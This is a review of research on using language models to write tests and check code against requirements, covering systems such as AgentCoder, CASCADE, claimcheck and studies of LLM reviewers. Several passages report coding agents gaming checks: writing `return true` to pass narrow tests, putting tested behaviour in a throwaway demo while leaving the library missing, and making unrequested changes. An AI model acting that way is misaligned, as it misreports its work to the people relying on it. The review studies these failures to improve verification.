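| Tests requiring the fault that still did so at the end of the history | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |

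In one case from SciPy, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test that expected the error. A developer who later fixed the check would see this test fail and have to work out whether the fix or the test was wrong.

Part of the problem is that many test generators keep a test only if it passes on the current code. A test that reveals a fault must fail on that code, so the generator will discard it or change its expected result. Charoosaei and colleagues told the model to revise its tests until they passed, but kept some that still failed after six turns. All the tests that revealed faults came from this group, so a tool that kept only passing tests would have discarded them.

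The last row of the table is less alarming than it looks. To follow a fault through a project's history, the researchers inserted it again into each later version of the code. The project's real developers had never seen the fault, so they had no reason to repair it or delete the test that required it. The test usually stopped requiring the fault only when developers rewrote the faulty lines for some other reason. The result shows that ordinary development rarely removes such tests by accident, but it does not show how long they last once users start reporting the bug.

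The projects' own tests would later have caught 36.3% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas. The faults were artificial, and Haiku is a small model. A stronger model might notice more faults, but it has no way to report them if it is instructed to make every test pass.

### Expected results from the requirement alone

In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) tested whether models could work out correct results without seeing any code. They took ten real bugs from a Java library and wrote a plain-language requirement for the behaviour that each repair had restored. Five models then wrote programs to calculate the expected result for any input. The researchers compared these programs with their own on a range of test cases.

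The best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the researchers' program in 88.9% of cases on average, and the weakest, Mistral-7B, in 66.2%. Four of the five models agreed more closely with the requirement than with the library's code, which is the desired result. All five handled a bug about time zones perfectly, but none did well on one about choosing a number type by counting decimal digits.

This is a pilot study with ten bugs and models that are now old. The requirements were also unusually helpful. The researchers wrote them from the repairs, so each one described exactly the behaviour that had gone wrong, which an ordinary requirement might never mention.

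A builder's tests can also be correct but incomplete. Sion and April tested their scheme on three small services that keep data between requests. The original programs were correct, so they planted 46 faults to compare the tests. A verifier in a fresh session detected more faults than the builder's own tests did (p = 0.006), mainly because the builder had overlooked subtle interactions between operations. The verifier occasionally expected a wrong result. A verifier from another company detected no more faults than a fresh instance of the same model.

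### What the test writer has to know

A test has to call the program, so its author needs to know something about how the program is built. For the pump controller, this interface would be enough:

```python
class PumpController:
    def __init__(self, limit_bar: float): ...
    def report_pressure(self, bar: float, at_second: float): ...
    def is_running(self) -> bool: ...
```

The test writer can now create a controller with a limit of 50 bar, give it a steady reading of 45 bar, raise the reading to 55 bar, and check one second later whether the pump has stopped. The interface supplies the names, the units and a way to simulate time. The writer may also need to know whether the pump starts switched on and what the controller should do with an impossible reading.

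An interface can also reveal the builder's decisions. If the first function had a setting called `averaging_seconds=10`, the test writer would know about the averaging and might allow ten seconds for it. To avoid this, the team could agree on the interface before anyone writes the code.

A test written from a requirement isn't independent if its writer also needs material from the finished program. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, describes a system that turns users' requests into scenarios without relying on the program, then uses the web page's HTML to turn the scenarios into test scripts.

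*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents write tests when the relevant code is hidden. The researchers collected 5,086 requirements, all written as behaviour-driven scenarios, from eight open-source projects. The agents received a requirement, the declarations of the functions it concerned, and a copy of the project without the code that implemented the behaviour. The researchers then ran the agents' tests on the complete program and on versions with small planted faults.

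OpenAI's Codex agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced the most working tests. Its tests passed on the complete program for 82.8% of the requirements, but only 33.8% of the requirements had tests that also caught every planted fault the developers' own test caught. Running Codex with GPT-6 Sol instead cost almost five times as much and lowered the second figure to 31.3%.

Of the tests that passed but missed faults, 90% to 99% fell short where the requirement was ambiguous about the starting conditions or didn't state the expected outcome. This suggests that the agents lacked information more than ability. The standard is also strict, because missing one fault counts as failure, and the developers may have tested things that weren't in the requirement. Still, a test that runs and passes may not have checked the whole requirement.

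### AgentCoder's separate test designer

*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system built around this separation. A programmer agent writes code from the task description. A test designer agent, which sees the same description but not the code, writes tests for ordinary, unusual and very large inputs. A script runs the tests and sends the error messages from any failures to the programmer, which revises the code. The cycle repeats until every test passes or the attempts run out.

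Using GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues compared a separate test designer with a single agent that wrote the code and then the tests in one conversation. On one benchmark, 87.8% of the separate designer's tests were correct, compared with 61.0% of the single agent's. The share of tasks solved was also higher with the separate designer, at 79.9% compared with 71.3%. The researchers suggest that the code may have biased the single agent's tests, or that doing two jobs may have distracted it. Their experiment can't separate these two effects.

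AgentCoder has no way to deal with a wrong test. The script treats every failure as a fault in the code, so a wrong expected result can lead the programmer agent to break a correct solution. If each test has an 87.8% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, a set of five has a 48% chance of containing at least one wrong test. The system still solved more tasks overall, but wrong tests may have caused some of its failures.

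CANDOR, a system by Xu and colleagues, instead starts by generating tests from the code, so the expected results may be wrong. Several models then separately compare each expected result with requirements drawn from the description, and another model combines their assessments into a correction. In the example, this should change 6 to 12. Removing this panel of models lowered the share of correct expected results by at least 6.7 percentage points. The panel can still agree on a wrong answer if the description is vague.

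### CASCADE's second program

Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, use tests to find places where a function and its documentation disagree. Their system works in four steps:

1. A model lists the behaviours described in the documentation and writes a test for each. It also receives details of the surrounding class, such as how to create an object and what other functions are available.
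2. The system runs the tests on the existing code. If they all pass, it reports nothing.
3. If any test fails, a model writes a new version of the function from the documentation, without seeing the original function's code.
4. The system runs the same tests on the new version and compares the results.

| Existing code | New code | How CASCADE interprets the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Evidence that the code and documentation disagree |
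| Fails | Fails | The test is probably wrong, so ignore it |
| Passes | Fails | The new code is probably wrong, so report nothing about this function |
| Passes | Passes | No sign of a disagreement |

For example, the Java function `startsWithAny` checks whether some text begins with any item on a list. Its documentation wrongly said that it ignored capitalization. A test that expects "HELLO World!" to begin with "hell" fails on the existing code and passes on a version written from the documentation, so CASCADE reports a conflict. A test that wrongly expects the text to begin with every item on the list would fail on both versions, so CASCADE would ignore it.

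This filter removes most false alarms, but it also discards more than half of the real conflicts that the tests find. Kiecker and colleagues tried the system on 71 functions whose documentation developers had later corrected, along with the corrected versions. Reporting every failed test would have found 41 of the conflicts and raised 27 false alarms. The full procedure found 15 conflicts and raised 2 false alarms, for a precision of 88% and a recall of 21%. When there were nine consistent functions for every inconsistent one, precision fell to 39%.

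Both false alarms occurred because the documentation was vague and the model made the same wrong assumption in the test and in the new code, which is a common-mode failure.

CASCADE can't determine whether the code or the documentation is wrong. In the `startsWithAny` example, the developers changed the documentation. In Bogus, a library that generates random data, its developers changed the code because a function crashed on some values its documentation allowed. In all, the researchers reported 13 new conflicts in real projects, and the developers have fixed 10.

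### Hiding the tests from the builder

The designs described so far hide the code from the tester. Some teams also hide the tests from the builder, because a builder that can read them may write code that passes them without meeting the requirement.

StrongDM, a software company, set up a team in which people neither write nor review code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, reports that the team's agents took shortcuts such as writing `return true` to pass a narrow test. The team now describes what users should be able to do in scenarios, which it often stores outside the codebase. Agents act out the scenarios, and a model judges whether the results would satisfy the user. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of all these attempts that would probably satisfy the user.

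The software manages permissions across services such as Slack and Jira, so the team built imitations of those services and can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares the arrangement to hiring an outside testing team. The comparison is reasonable, but McCarthy gives no figures for how many faults the scenarios catch or miss.

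A wrong scenario does less immediate damage here than a wrong test in AgentCoder, because it lowers the program's score rather than automatically rejecting the program. But the builder can't see the scenario, so it can't point out the mistake. An imitation of Slack that behaves differently from real Slack could also make a correct program look faulty or a faulty one look correct. McCarthy doesn't explain how the team finds such errors.

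*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a system that stores hidden tests where the building agent cannot access them and runs them in a separate environment after the agent finishes. Error messages can still reveal answers. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild existing applications, running the hidden tests on an incorrect program could reveal the exact expected text.

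Sion and April send the builder only an example of the failure: the input, what the program did, and which requirement it broke. This gives the builder enough to repair the fault without showing it the rest of the tests. If the test itself may be wrong, a person can compare the example with the specification.

### When a test fails, which side is wrong?

A builder that obeys its tests may write strange code to pass a wrong one. In one case from *Rebuild Dossier*, a test typed into a web page before the page was ready, faster than any real user would, and the text disappeared. The agent made the test pass by bypassing part of the page's framework, which made the code worse.

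Tests can also demand more than the specification does. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) tested how well four coding agents could build sets of checks from written specifications. None produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks, and the false alarms came from checks that required something the specification didn't. The agents made this mistake even though they had also seen a correct program, so the result doesn't show how often a tester without any code would make it.

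One way to look for wrong tests is to compare them with a separate reading of the task. In *SpecGuard* (2026), one agent, without seeing the tests, turns the task description into an executable formal specification. Another agent translates the tests into the same formal language, and the system then tries to prove that a test contradicts the specification. A proof means that no program can satisfy both, but it doesn't show which is wrong, because the first agent may have misunderstood the task.

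A simpler safeguard is to make each test cite the requirement it checks, as in *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of programs for industrial controllers. Suppose a test allows a pump 0.5 seconds to stop, and it fails because the pump took 0.8. If the cited requirement allows one second, the test is wrong. If the requirement gives no time limit, the tester has invented one, and the customer should decide on the limit before the builder changes anything.

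## Checking code against requirements one at a time

Tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and some requirements are hard to test. A reviewer can instead go through the requirements one by one, find the relevant code, and judge whether it meets each requirement. Human IV&V teams already trace requirements to code this way. Language models can do it much faster, but in experiments they have rejected a lot of correct code.

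### How the check works

Suppose the specification of a pump controller contains three requirements:

- R1: The pump stops within one second when the pressure passes 50 bar.
- R2: The controller logs the time and pressure of every shutdown.
- R3: The controller never starts the pump when the pressure is above 45 bar.

An agent writes this code, which receives one pressure reading per second:

```python
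class PumpController:
    def __init__(self):
        self.running = False
        self.readings = []
        self.log = []

    def start(self):
        if self.readings and self.readings[-1][1] <= 45:
            self.running = True

    def report_pressure(self, bar, second):
        self.readings.append((second, bar))
        recent = [b for s, b in self.readings if s > second - 10]
        if self.running and sum(recent) / len(recent) > 50:
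            self.running = False
            self.log.append((second, bar))
        elif not self.running and bar < 30:
            self.running = True
```

The reviewer's findings fit in a traceability table:

| Requirement | Code | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: stop within one second above 50 bar | `report_pressure` | Not met | After a jump from 45 to 55 bar, the average takes five seconds to pass 50 |
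| R2: log every shutdown | `report_pressure` | Met | The only branch that stops the pump also logs the time and pressure |
| R3: never start above 45 bar | `start`, `report_pressure` | Met | Both places that start the pump check the latest reading |
| None | Last two lines of `report_pressure` | Unrequested | The pump starts by itself whenever the pressure is below 30 bar |

The last row comes from working backwards from the code to the requirements. An automatic restart could injure someone repairing the pump, and a reviewer who checked only R1 to R3 might never mention it.

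*VSpector* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to check two processor designs against the official specifications of RISC-V, an open standard for how processors behave. A model first rewrote each rule so that it made sense on its own. For example, one rule required processors to ignore certain bits of a value, but the specification named the instruction concerned elsewhere in the section, so the model had to add the name. The researchers checked each of that section's ten rules separately so that the model could focus on it.

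Checking the rule about ignored bits exposed a real bug that was visible only by reading four files together. One file sets the lengths of two kinds of identifier to 16 and 14 bits. Another defines a 16-bit field that both kinds share, a third copies the value into that field, and a fourth compares the field with a 14-bit identifier. Two bits that the processor should ignore therefore affect the comparison, so the processor can keep outdated address translations in memory.

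When a model splits a specification into rules, the rules can differ between runs on the same document. Zhou and colleagues at NIO sometimes saw this even at the model's most predictable setting, so they ran the extraction up to three times and merged the results.

Each verdict needs evidence, because a function called `stop_pump` may not stop the pump. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) allows the verifier to mark work as done only if a check it ran itself shows that the requirement holds. Inconclusive checks and ambiguous requirements count against the work. This reduces false acceptance, but it also leads the verifier to reject work that may be correct.

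A third verdict lets a verifier avoid choosing between pass and fail when it lacks enough evidence. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), the verifier labels the evidence as supporting, contradicting or insufficient. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checks for agents' work, marks a requirement as unchecked if none of the available evidence could show whether it was met.

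Looking for unrequested behaviour is worthwhile because agents often do more than the task requires. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of such overreach, agents made unintended changes to function bodies in up to 59% of coding cases. But every program also needs supporting code that no customer would ask for. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) has a workable rule that counts a new helper function as necessary if the requested function calls it. By similar reasoning, the pump controller's list of readings is fine because R1 and R3 depend on it, but the automatic restart is not, because nothing depends on it.

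### Finding the code for each requirement

Finding the relevant code is a separate task from judging it. The link from R1 to `report_pressure` is correct even though the code violates R1. A reviewer that misses a relevant file may report a working feature as missing or overlook a violation.

*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of finding links between requirements and code. The study used GPT-5 on three Java projects, for tourism, healthcare and drones, and checked the links GPT-5 found against existing lists of correct links.

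- **Retrieval:** a search selects the 20 files most similar to the requirement, and the model judges each file separately.
- **Single agent:** the model reads the requirement and all the code, then lists the relevant files.
- **Self-verifying:** a critic looks for wrong links in the single agent's list, and another agent revises the list.
- **Debating:** one agent argues for including files and another for excluding them. Each responds to the other's choices, and a judge decides.

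The researchers tried a cautious prompt and a broad one, which told the model to prefer wrong links to missed ones. They scored the results with F2, which gives more weight to recall than F1 does. For precision P and recall R, F2 is 5PR / (4P + R). The table shows averages across the three projects.

| Approach | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Cautious | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
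| Retrieval | Broad | 30.2% | 55.1% | 46.6% |
| Single agent | Cautious | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| Single agent | Broad | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% |
| Self-verifying | Broad | 26.9% | 66.5% | 49.4% |
| Debating | Cautious | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% |
| Debating | Broad | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% |

Debating did best overall, but only slightly better than self-verification. The single agent's advantage over retrieval depends on the prompt. With the broad prompt, the agent found many more of the correct links but also listed so many wrong ones that its F2 was no higher. But the 20 files that retrieval selected included only about 60% of the correct links on average, and the model could not recover the rest.

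Banerjee and colleagues also read the requirements and code to see where each approach worked best. Retrieval suited requirements that use the same words as the code. The single agent did well when the code had accurate documentation and consistent names, but it was more vulnerable to misleading comments, such as a mistranslated one in the tourism project that reversed the condition under which a function returns nothing.

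Debate between agents helped most when the evidence was indirect. One healthcare requirement was to show a lab procedure with the names of the patient and technician. The procedure's record stores only identification numbers, so the program looks up the names in a class documented as handling authentication. With the cautious prompt, the single agent found one of the six relevant files and the debating agents found three. With the broad prompt, the debating agents found four but listed 16 files in all.

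*R2Code* (Wang, Mao et al., 2026) breaks the comparison into four parts. A model compares the requirement's purpose with the code's purpose, the required actions with the control flow, the conditions with changes to variables, and the expected outputs with the return values. It scores each match in both directions and combines the scores. It then writes an explanation of the link between the requirement and the code, and adjusts the score according to how well the explanation fits the requirement.

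R2Code's F1 averaged 0.73 across five datasets, while the best alternative on each dataset averaged 0.68. It used 42% fewer tokens than a standard retrieval system on the healthcare dataset. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss evidence when the code for a requirement is highly scattered.

In the final check, the model compares the explanation with the requirement but not with the code, so an explanation that wrongly claimed the pump stops immediately would still fit R1. The reported cost per correct link is also unreliable, because it is calculated as if R2Code found all 1,156 correct links in the healthcare dataset, although its reported recall was 70.5%.

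### Recording the links during development

A builder can avoid much of this searching by recording the links between requirements and code as it works. *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that clarify the requirements, design the program, write the code and test it. A fifth agent, the validator, maintains a graph that links each part of the requirements to the design and each part of the design to the code. If a link is missing, the validator tells the designer or developer what to add, for up to three rounds.

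With Gemini 2.5 Flash, TraceDev wrote programs that passed 53.6% of the tests for a tourism system and 56.8% for a school system. Programs from ChatDev, the better of two existing agent teams, passed 23.4% and 24.7%. A model wrote the tests with access to the original systems' code, so they may favour one way of meeting the requirements.

Results with a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, help show what the links contributed. A model judged that TraceDev's tourism programs contained 54.8% of the tested behaviours, falling to 39.9% without the validator. Removing the tester reduced correctness most, cutting the share of tests passed from 47.2% to 13.9%. So the graph helped the agents include more of what the customer wanted, but they still needed to run the code to make it work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that wrong links can also cause unnecessary changes.

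*ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) makes the links between requirements and code part of the program. A tool turns each requirement into a named code element, and developers refer to that element in the code and tests that deal with the requirement. If somebody withdraws a requirement, developers first see warnings. After a grace period, the tool deletes the element, and any code that still refers to it no longer compiles.

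The links also make gaps easy to find. In Schlathölter's example of a sensor system, neither the code nor the tests refer to the requirement to log validation failures. The tool can also flag a requirement that changed after its code was last edited, for example because the customer added a check on the unit of measurement.

But a link shows only that the developer claims to have dealt with a requirement. An agent could attach R1 to the ten-second average, and the program would still compile. Schlathölter acknowledges this limit and suggests having a model judge whether the linked code plausibly meets the requirement. The reviewer should check such a link, as they would a comment.

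### Judging whether the code satisfies the requirement

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether five models could judge if a program met its requirement. They collected over 700 short Python tasks from three benchmarks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models received the task description and one program, without any tests.

The researchers used three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for a short explanation, and the full prompt asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of correct programs that the model rejected, and the second is the percentage of faulty programs that it accepted.

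On the HumanEval benchmark, the results were:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |

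On MBPP, most of the false rejection rates were higher:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9 / 3.7 | 74.1 / 0.0 | 87.9 / about 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7 / 10.3 | 35.1 / 11.1 | 39.6 / 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5 / 6.6 | 55.7 / 6.9 | 62.3 / 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 / 3.6 | 91.9 / 0.4 | 88.2 / 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9 / 5.3 | 47.8 / 7.1 | 74.3 / 4.3 |

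On the third benchmark, QuixBugs, the models rejected 25% to 52.5% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 32.5% to 77.5% with the full prompt. Mistral also accepted 40% of the faulty programs when it gave only a verdict.

The full prompt led to more false rejections than asking only for a verdict, for every model on every benchmark. Asking for an explanation alone more than doubled GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval and MBPP but reduced Mistral's on all three benchmarks.

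Jin and Chen think the extra instructions made models look too hard for faults. The order of the steps supports this. The models had to give the verdict before the explanation and the fix, so writing the explanation couldn't have caused them to reject the program. Instead, the request for an explanation or a fix apparently lowered their threshold for calling the code wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reasoning before the verdict would help or harm.

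The researchers classified the reasons for 4,190 wrong rejections. The most common, at 48%, was an alleged general error in the logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. Others were invented requirements (14%), alleged boundary mistakes, such as "less than" instead of "at most" (13%), and misreadings of the task (12%). Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some rejections may have been reasonable, because a vague task can allow more than one behaviour and the benchmark's solution follows only one.

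The models' explanations also did not reliably match their verdicts. When the two conflicted, GPT-4o had usually rejected a program that its explanation supported, while Gemini had usually accepted a program despite describing a fault in it. When models correctly rejected a faulty program, they described the symptom correctly in at least 91% of cases but identified the type of fault in only 38% to 75%, so a developer who trusted the diagnosis could repair the wrong thing.

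### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen use the model's proposed fix to check its verdict. Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a non-empty list. The model rejects a correct program because it would crash on an empty list, and proposes a version that handles one. The two programs give the same result on every input the task allows, so the objection was unfounded.

Their filter runs the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests, and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description:

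| Original | Fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same results | Accept the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original, because the fix made it worse |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the model again, up to twice; if this settles nothing, keep the rejection |

Averaged across the five models, false rejection fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance never rose by more than 2.5 percentage points.

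These gains are larger than a specification-only reviewer should expect, because the filter had access to the benchmark's own tests. A team that already has reliable tests can simply run them on the original program. A more useful experiment would use only tests written from the requirement, some of which would be wrong. Still, it is sensible to ask a reviewer for an input on which the program fails, and to run the program on that input before believing the objection.

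### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate reviewer can raise mostly false alarms if few requirements are violated. Suppose a program has 100 requirements and violates 5. The reviewer has 90% recall and falsely rejects 20% of the requirements that the program meets. On average, it will raise

- 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 real alarms
- 0.20 × 95 = 19 false alarms

Only 4.5 of the 23.5 alarms are real, or 19%. In general, if v is the share of requirements violated, r the recall and f the false rejection rate, then

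precision = r·v / (r·v + f·(1 − v))

Cutting the false rejection rate to 5% would raise precision from 19% to 49%, whereas perfect recall would raise it only to 21%.

Jin and Chen's experiment suggests that 20% is not a pessimistic figure. When Claude gave only a verdict on HumanEval programs, it rejected 26.2% of the correct ones and caught 97.6% of the faulty ones. At those rates, about one alarm in six would be real in this example. But all five models tested are now old, and nobody appears to have published a similar test of the leading models of late 2026.

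Newer evidence is less direct. Zhou and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and found no false alarms among the findings they inspected at NIO, although a few were disputed because links between requirements and code were missing. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a reviewing agent blocked 15 of 20 artifacts at their first review, including every specification and task file. The researchers could not independently check how many of these objections were right.

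A second check can remove many false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 20% of the false ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, about four real and four false alarms remain. Precision rises to 52%, but recall falls from 90% to 81%. A fresh instance of the same model would probably remove fewer false alarms, because it may misread the same requirements.

Jia and colleagues' second check gathered new evidence on each suspected violation by retrieving other relevant parts of the specification and more of the processor's code. Of the 217 suspected violations that remained after this check, 148 were real, a precision of 68.2%. The real violations came from 73 separate bugs, 42 of them previously unknown, and developers have fixed 19 of the new ones.

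### What separate checks miss

Code can meet two requirements separately and still fail when they interact. Suppose the pump controller writes each log entry to a disk before it stops the pump. A reviewer checking R2 finds the log entry, and a reviewer checking R1 finds that the pump normally stops in time. But if the disk is full, the write fails, the program crashes, and the pump keeps running.

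Checking every pair of requirements isn't practical, because 100 requirements form 4,950 pairs. The traceability table can narrow the search. R1 and R2 both point to `report_pressure`, so a reviewer could check them together and ask what happens if one part of the function fails. This would still miss requirements that interact through shared data or hardware.

Some requirements also apply to much of the program. In the drone project that Banerjee and colleagues studied, one requirement was that every waypoint have a longitude, latitude and altitude. This requirement applied to 76 of the 184 files, but the single agent with the cautious prompt found only two of them. Qualities such as speed under load or ease of maintenance are harder still to check, because they may not depend on any particular file. The reviewer has to measure the running system or examine its overall structure.

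Finally, an agent can satisfy individual checks without delivering the product. *Building to the Test* (2026) had agents build a software library, meaning code for other programs to use. When the agents could use the tests, they passed them by putting the tested behaviour in a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. A reviewer who checked only the demo's behaviour could mark every requirement as met, so reviewers also need to confirm that the code they check is the code the customer will use.

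## Checking code by reconstructing the instruction it answers

A reviewer who checks code against a requirement already knows what the code should do, and may see what they expect. Instruction reconstruction avoids this by splitting the work between two models, or two sessions of the same model. A describer reads only the code and writes the instruction the code seems to answer. A judge compares this text with the real instruction.

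Suppose the instruction is to remove the front element from a list and return the rest, and a builder writes:

```python
def remove_front(items):
    return items[0:len(items) - 1]
```

The slice drops the last element instead of the first. A reviewer who has just read the instruction sees a function with the right name that returns a list one element shorter, and could easily approve it. A describer without the instruction has to work out what the slice does, and might write "Returns every element except the last." The judge then only has to notice that "last" in the description doesn't match "front" in the instruction.

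The example comes from *claimcheck* by Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), where a describer given the equivalent formal statement described it correctly despite the misleading name. Other describers may trust the name or copy a docstring that repeats the instruction, so it makes sense to remove both before the describer sees the code.

### Does hiding the instruction help?

Amster and colleagues tested the method on formal specifications, which state in a machine-readable language what a program or theorem must guarantee. A program called a verifier can prove that code meets such a specification, but it can't prove that the specification describes what the customer wanted. For example, if the specification for a sorting function only requires the output to be in increasing order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it.

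The researchers collected 3,234 pairs of plain-English requirements and formal statements. Of these, 362 were specifications for short programs in the language Dafny, and the rest were mathematics competition problems in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. They used pairs with deliberate mismatches, such as a changed number or a negated statement. They also rewrote 1,029 correct statements without changing the meaning, so that a judge couldn't score well just by spotting edits.

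Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them using a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. For comparison, Sonnet also judged each requirement and formal statement directly, both with and without that list. The score is the average of the percentage of correct statements accepted and the percentage of mismatches caught.

| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
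|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Direct judging with the list | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| Blind description; judge also sees the formal statement | 91.7 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Blind description; judge sees only the description | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

Most of the gain came from fewer false rejections. Direct judging with the list accepted 66.5% to 85.6% of correct statements, depending on the language, while the best version of claimcheck accepted 77.8% to 91.7%. The share of mismatches caught rose slightly on Dafny, from 92.3% to 94.5%, but fell on Lean, from 95.9% to 88.4%. This is a little surprising, because hiding the instruction is usually meant to stop the reviewer from approving too easily.

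Another comparison does support that argument. When the describer could see the requirement, the share of mismatches the judge caught was 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points lower, and the judge accepted at least as many correct statements. Seeing the requirement apparently biased the descriptions toward matching it.

The benefit also depends on the judge. Two weaker models gained up to 27 points over direct judging. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, already scored 92.2 to 95.6 when judging directly with the list, and adding the description changed its score by less than a point. These comparisons used the version that also shows the judge the formal statement, so the better version might still help a strong judge.

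An earlier experiment had the opposite result. Amster and colleagues cite Mathesis, a 2025 system for turning mathematics into Lean, whose developers compared the two methods using DeepSeek-V3 throughout. Direct judging reached an F1 of 0.85, while the round trip through English reached only 0.65. The difference is hard to attribute to a weak judge, since weak judges gained the most from claimcheck.

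The kind of error may matter more. The Mathesis statements contained mistakes made by models and labelled by people. In claimcheck, simple negations made up 92% of the mismatches in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and a negation is hard to leave out of a description. The claimcheck statements were also short. A description of a long program has to omit some details, possibly including the fault.

### Descriptions that leave out the fault

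"Stops the pump when the pressure is too high" describes both a correct pump controller and a faulty one that averages its readings over ten seconds. A judge who compares that sentence with the instruction cannot find the fault.

Models often describe what code appears to be meant to do instead of what it does. Khatib, Vasilescu and Pu (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, made small changes to the behaviour of 50 human-written programs and checked whether models' summaries reflected them. Only 49.3% of the summaries of the 150 altered versions were accurate.

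The describer may even correct the fault in its description. Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*, had models translate faulty Java functions into English and then write new code from the English. One description said that a faulty function "returns the largest prime factor of the number passed in", which is what the function should have done.

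With GPT-4, this process produced code that passed all the tests for 100 of 164 faulty functions, and the researchers judged 97 of the repairs correct. They allowed up to ten attempts per function, so these results don't show how often a single description omits the fault. Descriptions could also add behaviour that the code didn't have. Some mentioned several kinds of bracket when the code checked only round ones, apparently because of the function's name.

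This tendency is useful for repairing code. *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025) reports useful but limited results from trying this. A reviewer, however, needs a description that preserves every mistake.

Every sentence of the description can be true while the description still omits the one behaviour that matters. *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* reports that people almost always agreed that the code implemented the requirements a model generated from it, but this agreement doesn't show that the requirements were complete.

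One solution is to have the model write less of the description. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) translate Python into plain English mostly by fixed rules, which preserve the conditions, loops and calculations. A model writes only short phrases for code that would otherwise be hard to read, such as calls to software libraries. For the pump, such a translation would have to mention that the program divides the sum of the recent readings by their number before comparing the result with 50.

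The researchers examined bugs in programs that two models wrote for 148 difficult tasks. Two programmers decided whether each bug was visible in the plain-English version:

| Model that wrote the code | Bugs examined | Visible in the description |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 191 | 156 (82%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 203 | 169 (83%) |

Readers could judge 86% to 90% of the visible bugs from the faulty line and a few lines around it. Most of the bugs that weren't visible involved details of Python, such as what a library function returns or which arguments it expects.

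These figures measure how much information the descriptions preserved, not how many bugs a reviewer would find. The programmers had the test cases and error messages, so they already knew something was wrong. Also, 44% to 47% of the visible bugs arose because the instruction left something open. The judge can ask about the choice made there, but that choice doesn't contradict the instruction.

### Comparing the two texts

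A cheap way to compare the description with the instruction is to calculate how similar they are. *Bridging LLM-Generated Code and Requirements* (2025) describes an early version that treats scores above 0.65 as a very close match. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EstRTL*, applied the idea to hardware designs. Their score combines the similarity of words and sentences, the overlap in keywords, and a model's own assessment. The keyword part is

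1 − (missing keywords + extra keywords) / (all keywords in either text)

Comparing keywords can miss serious faults. One instruction asked for the inverse of b in the upper half of the output and the inverse of a in the lower half, but a model swapped them. An accurate description of the faulty design could use exactly the same keywords as the instruction and would then score a perfect 1. By contrast, a description of a circuit that counts ones scored 0.5, partly because it omitted the words "implement", "circuit" and "population". The model's own assessment of that circuit was 0.98.

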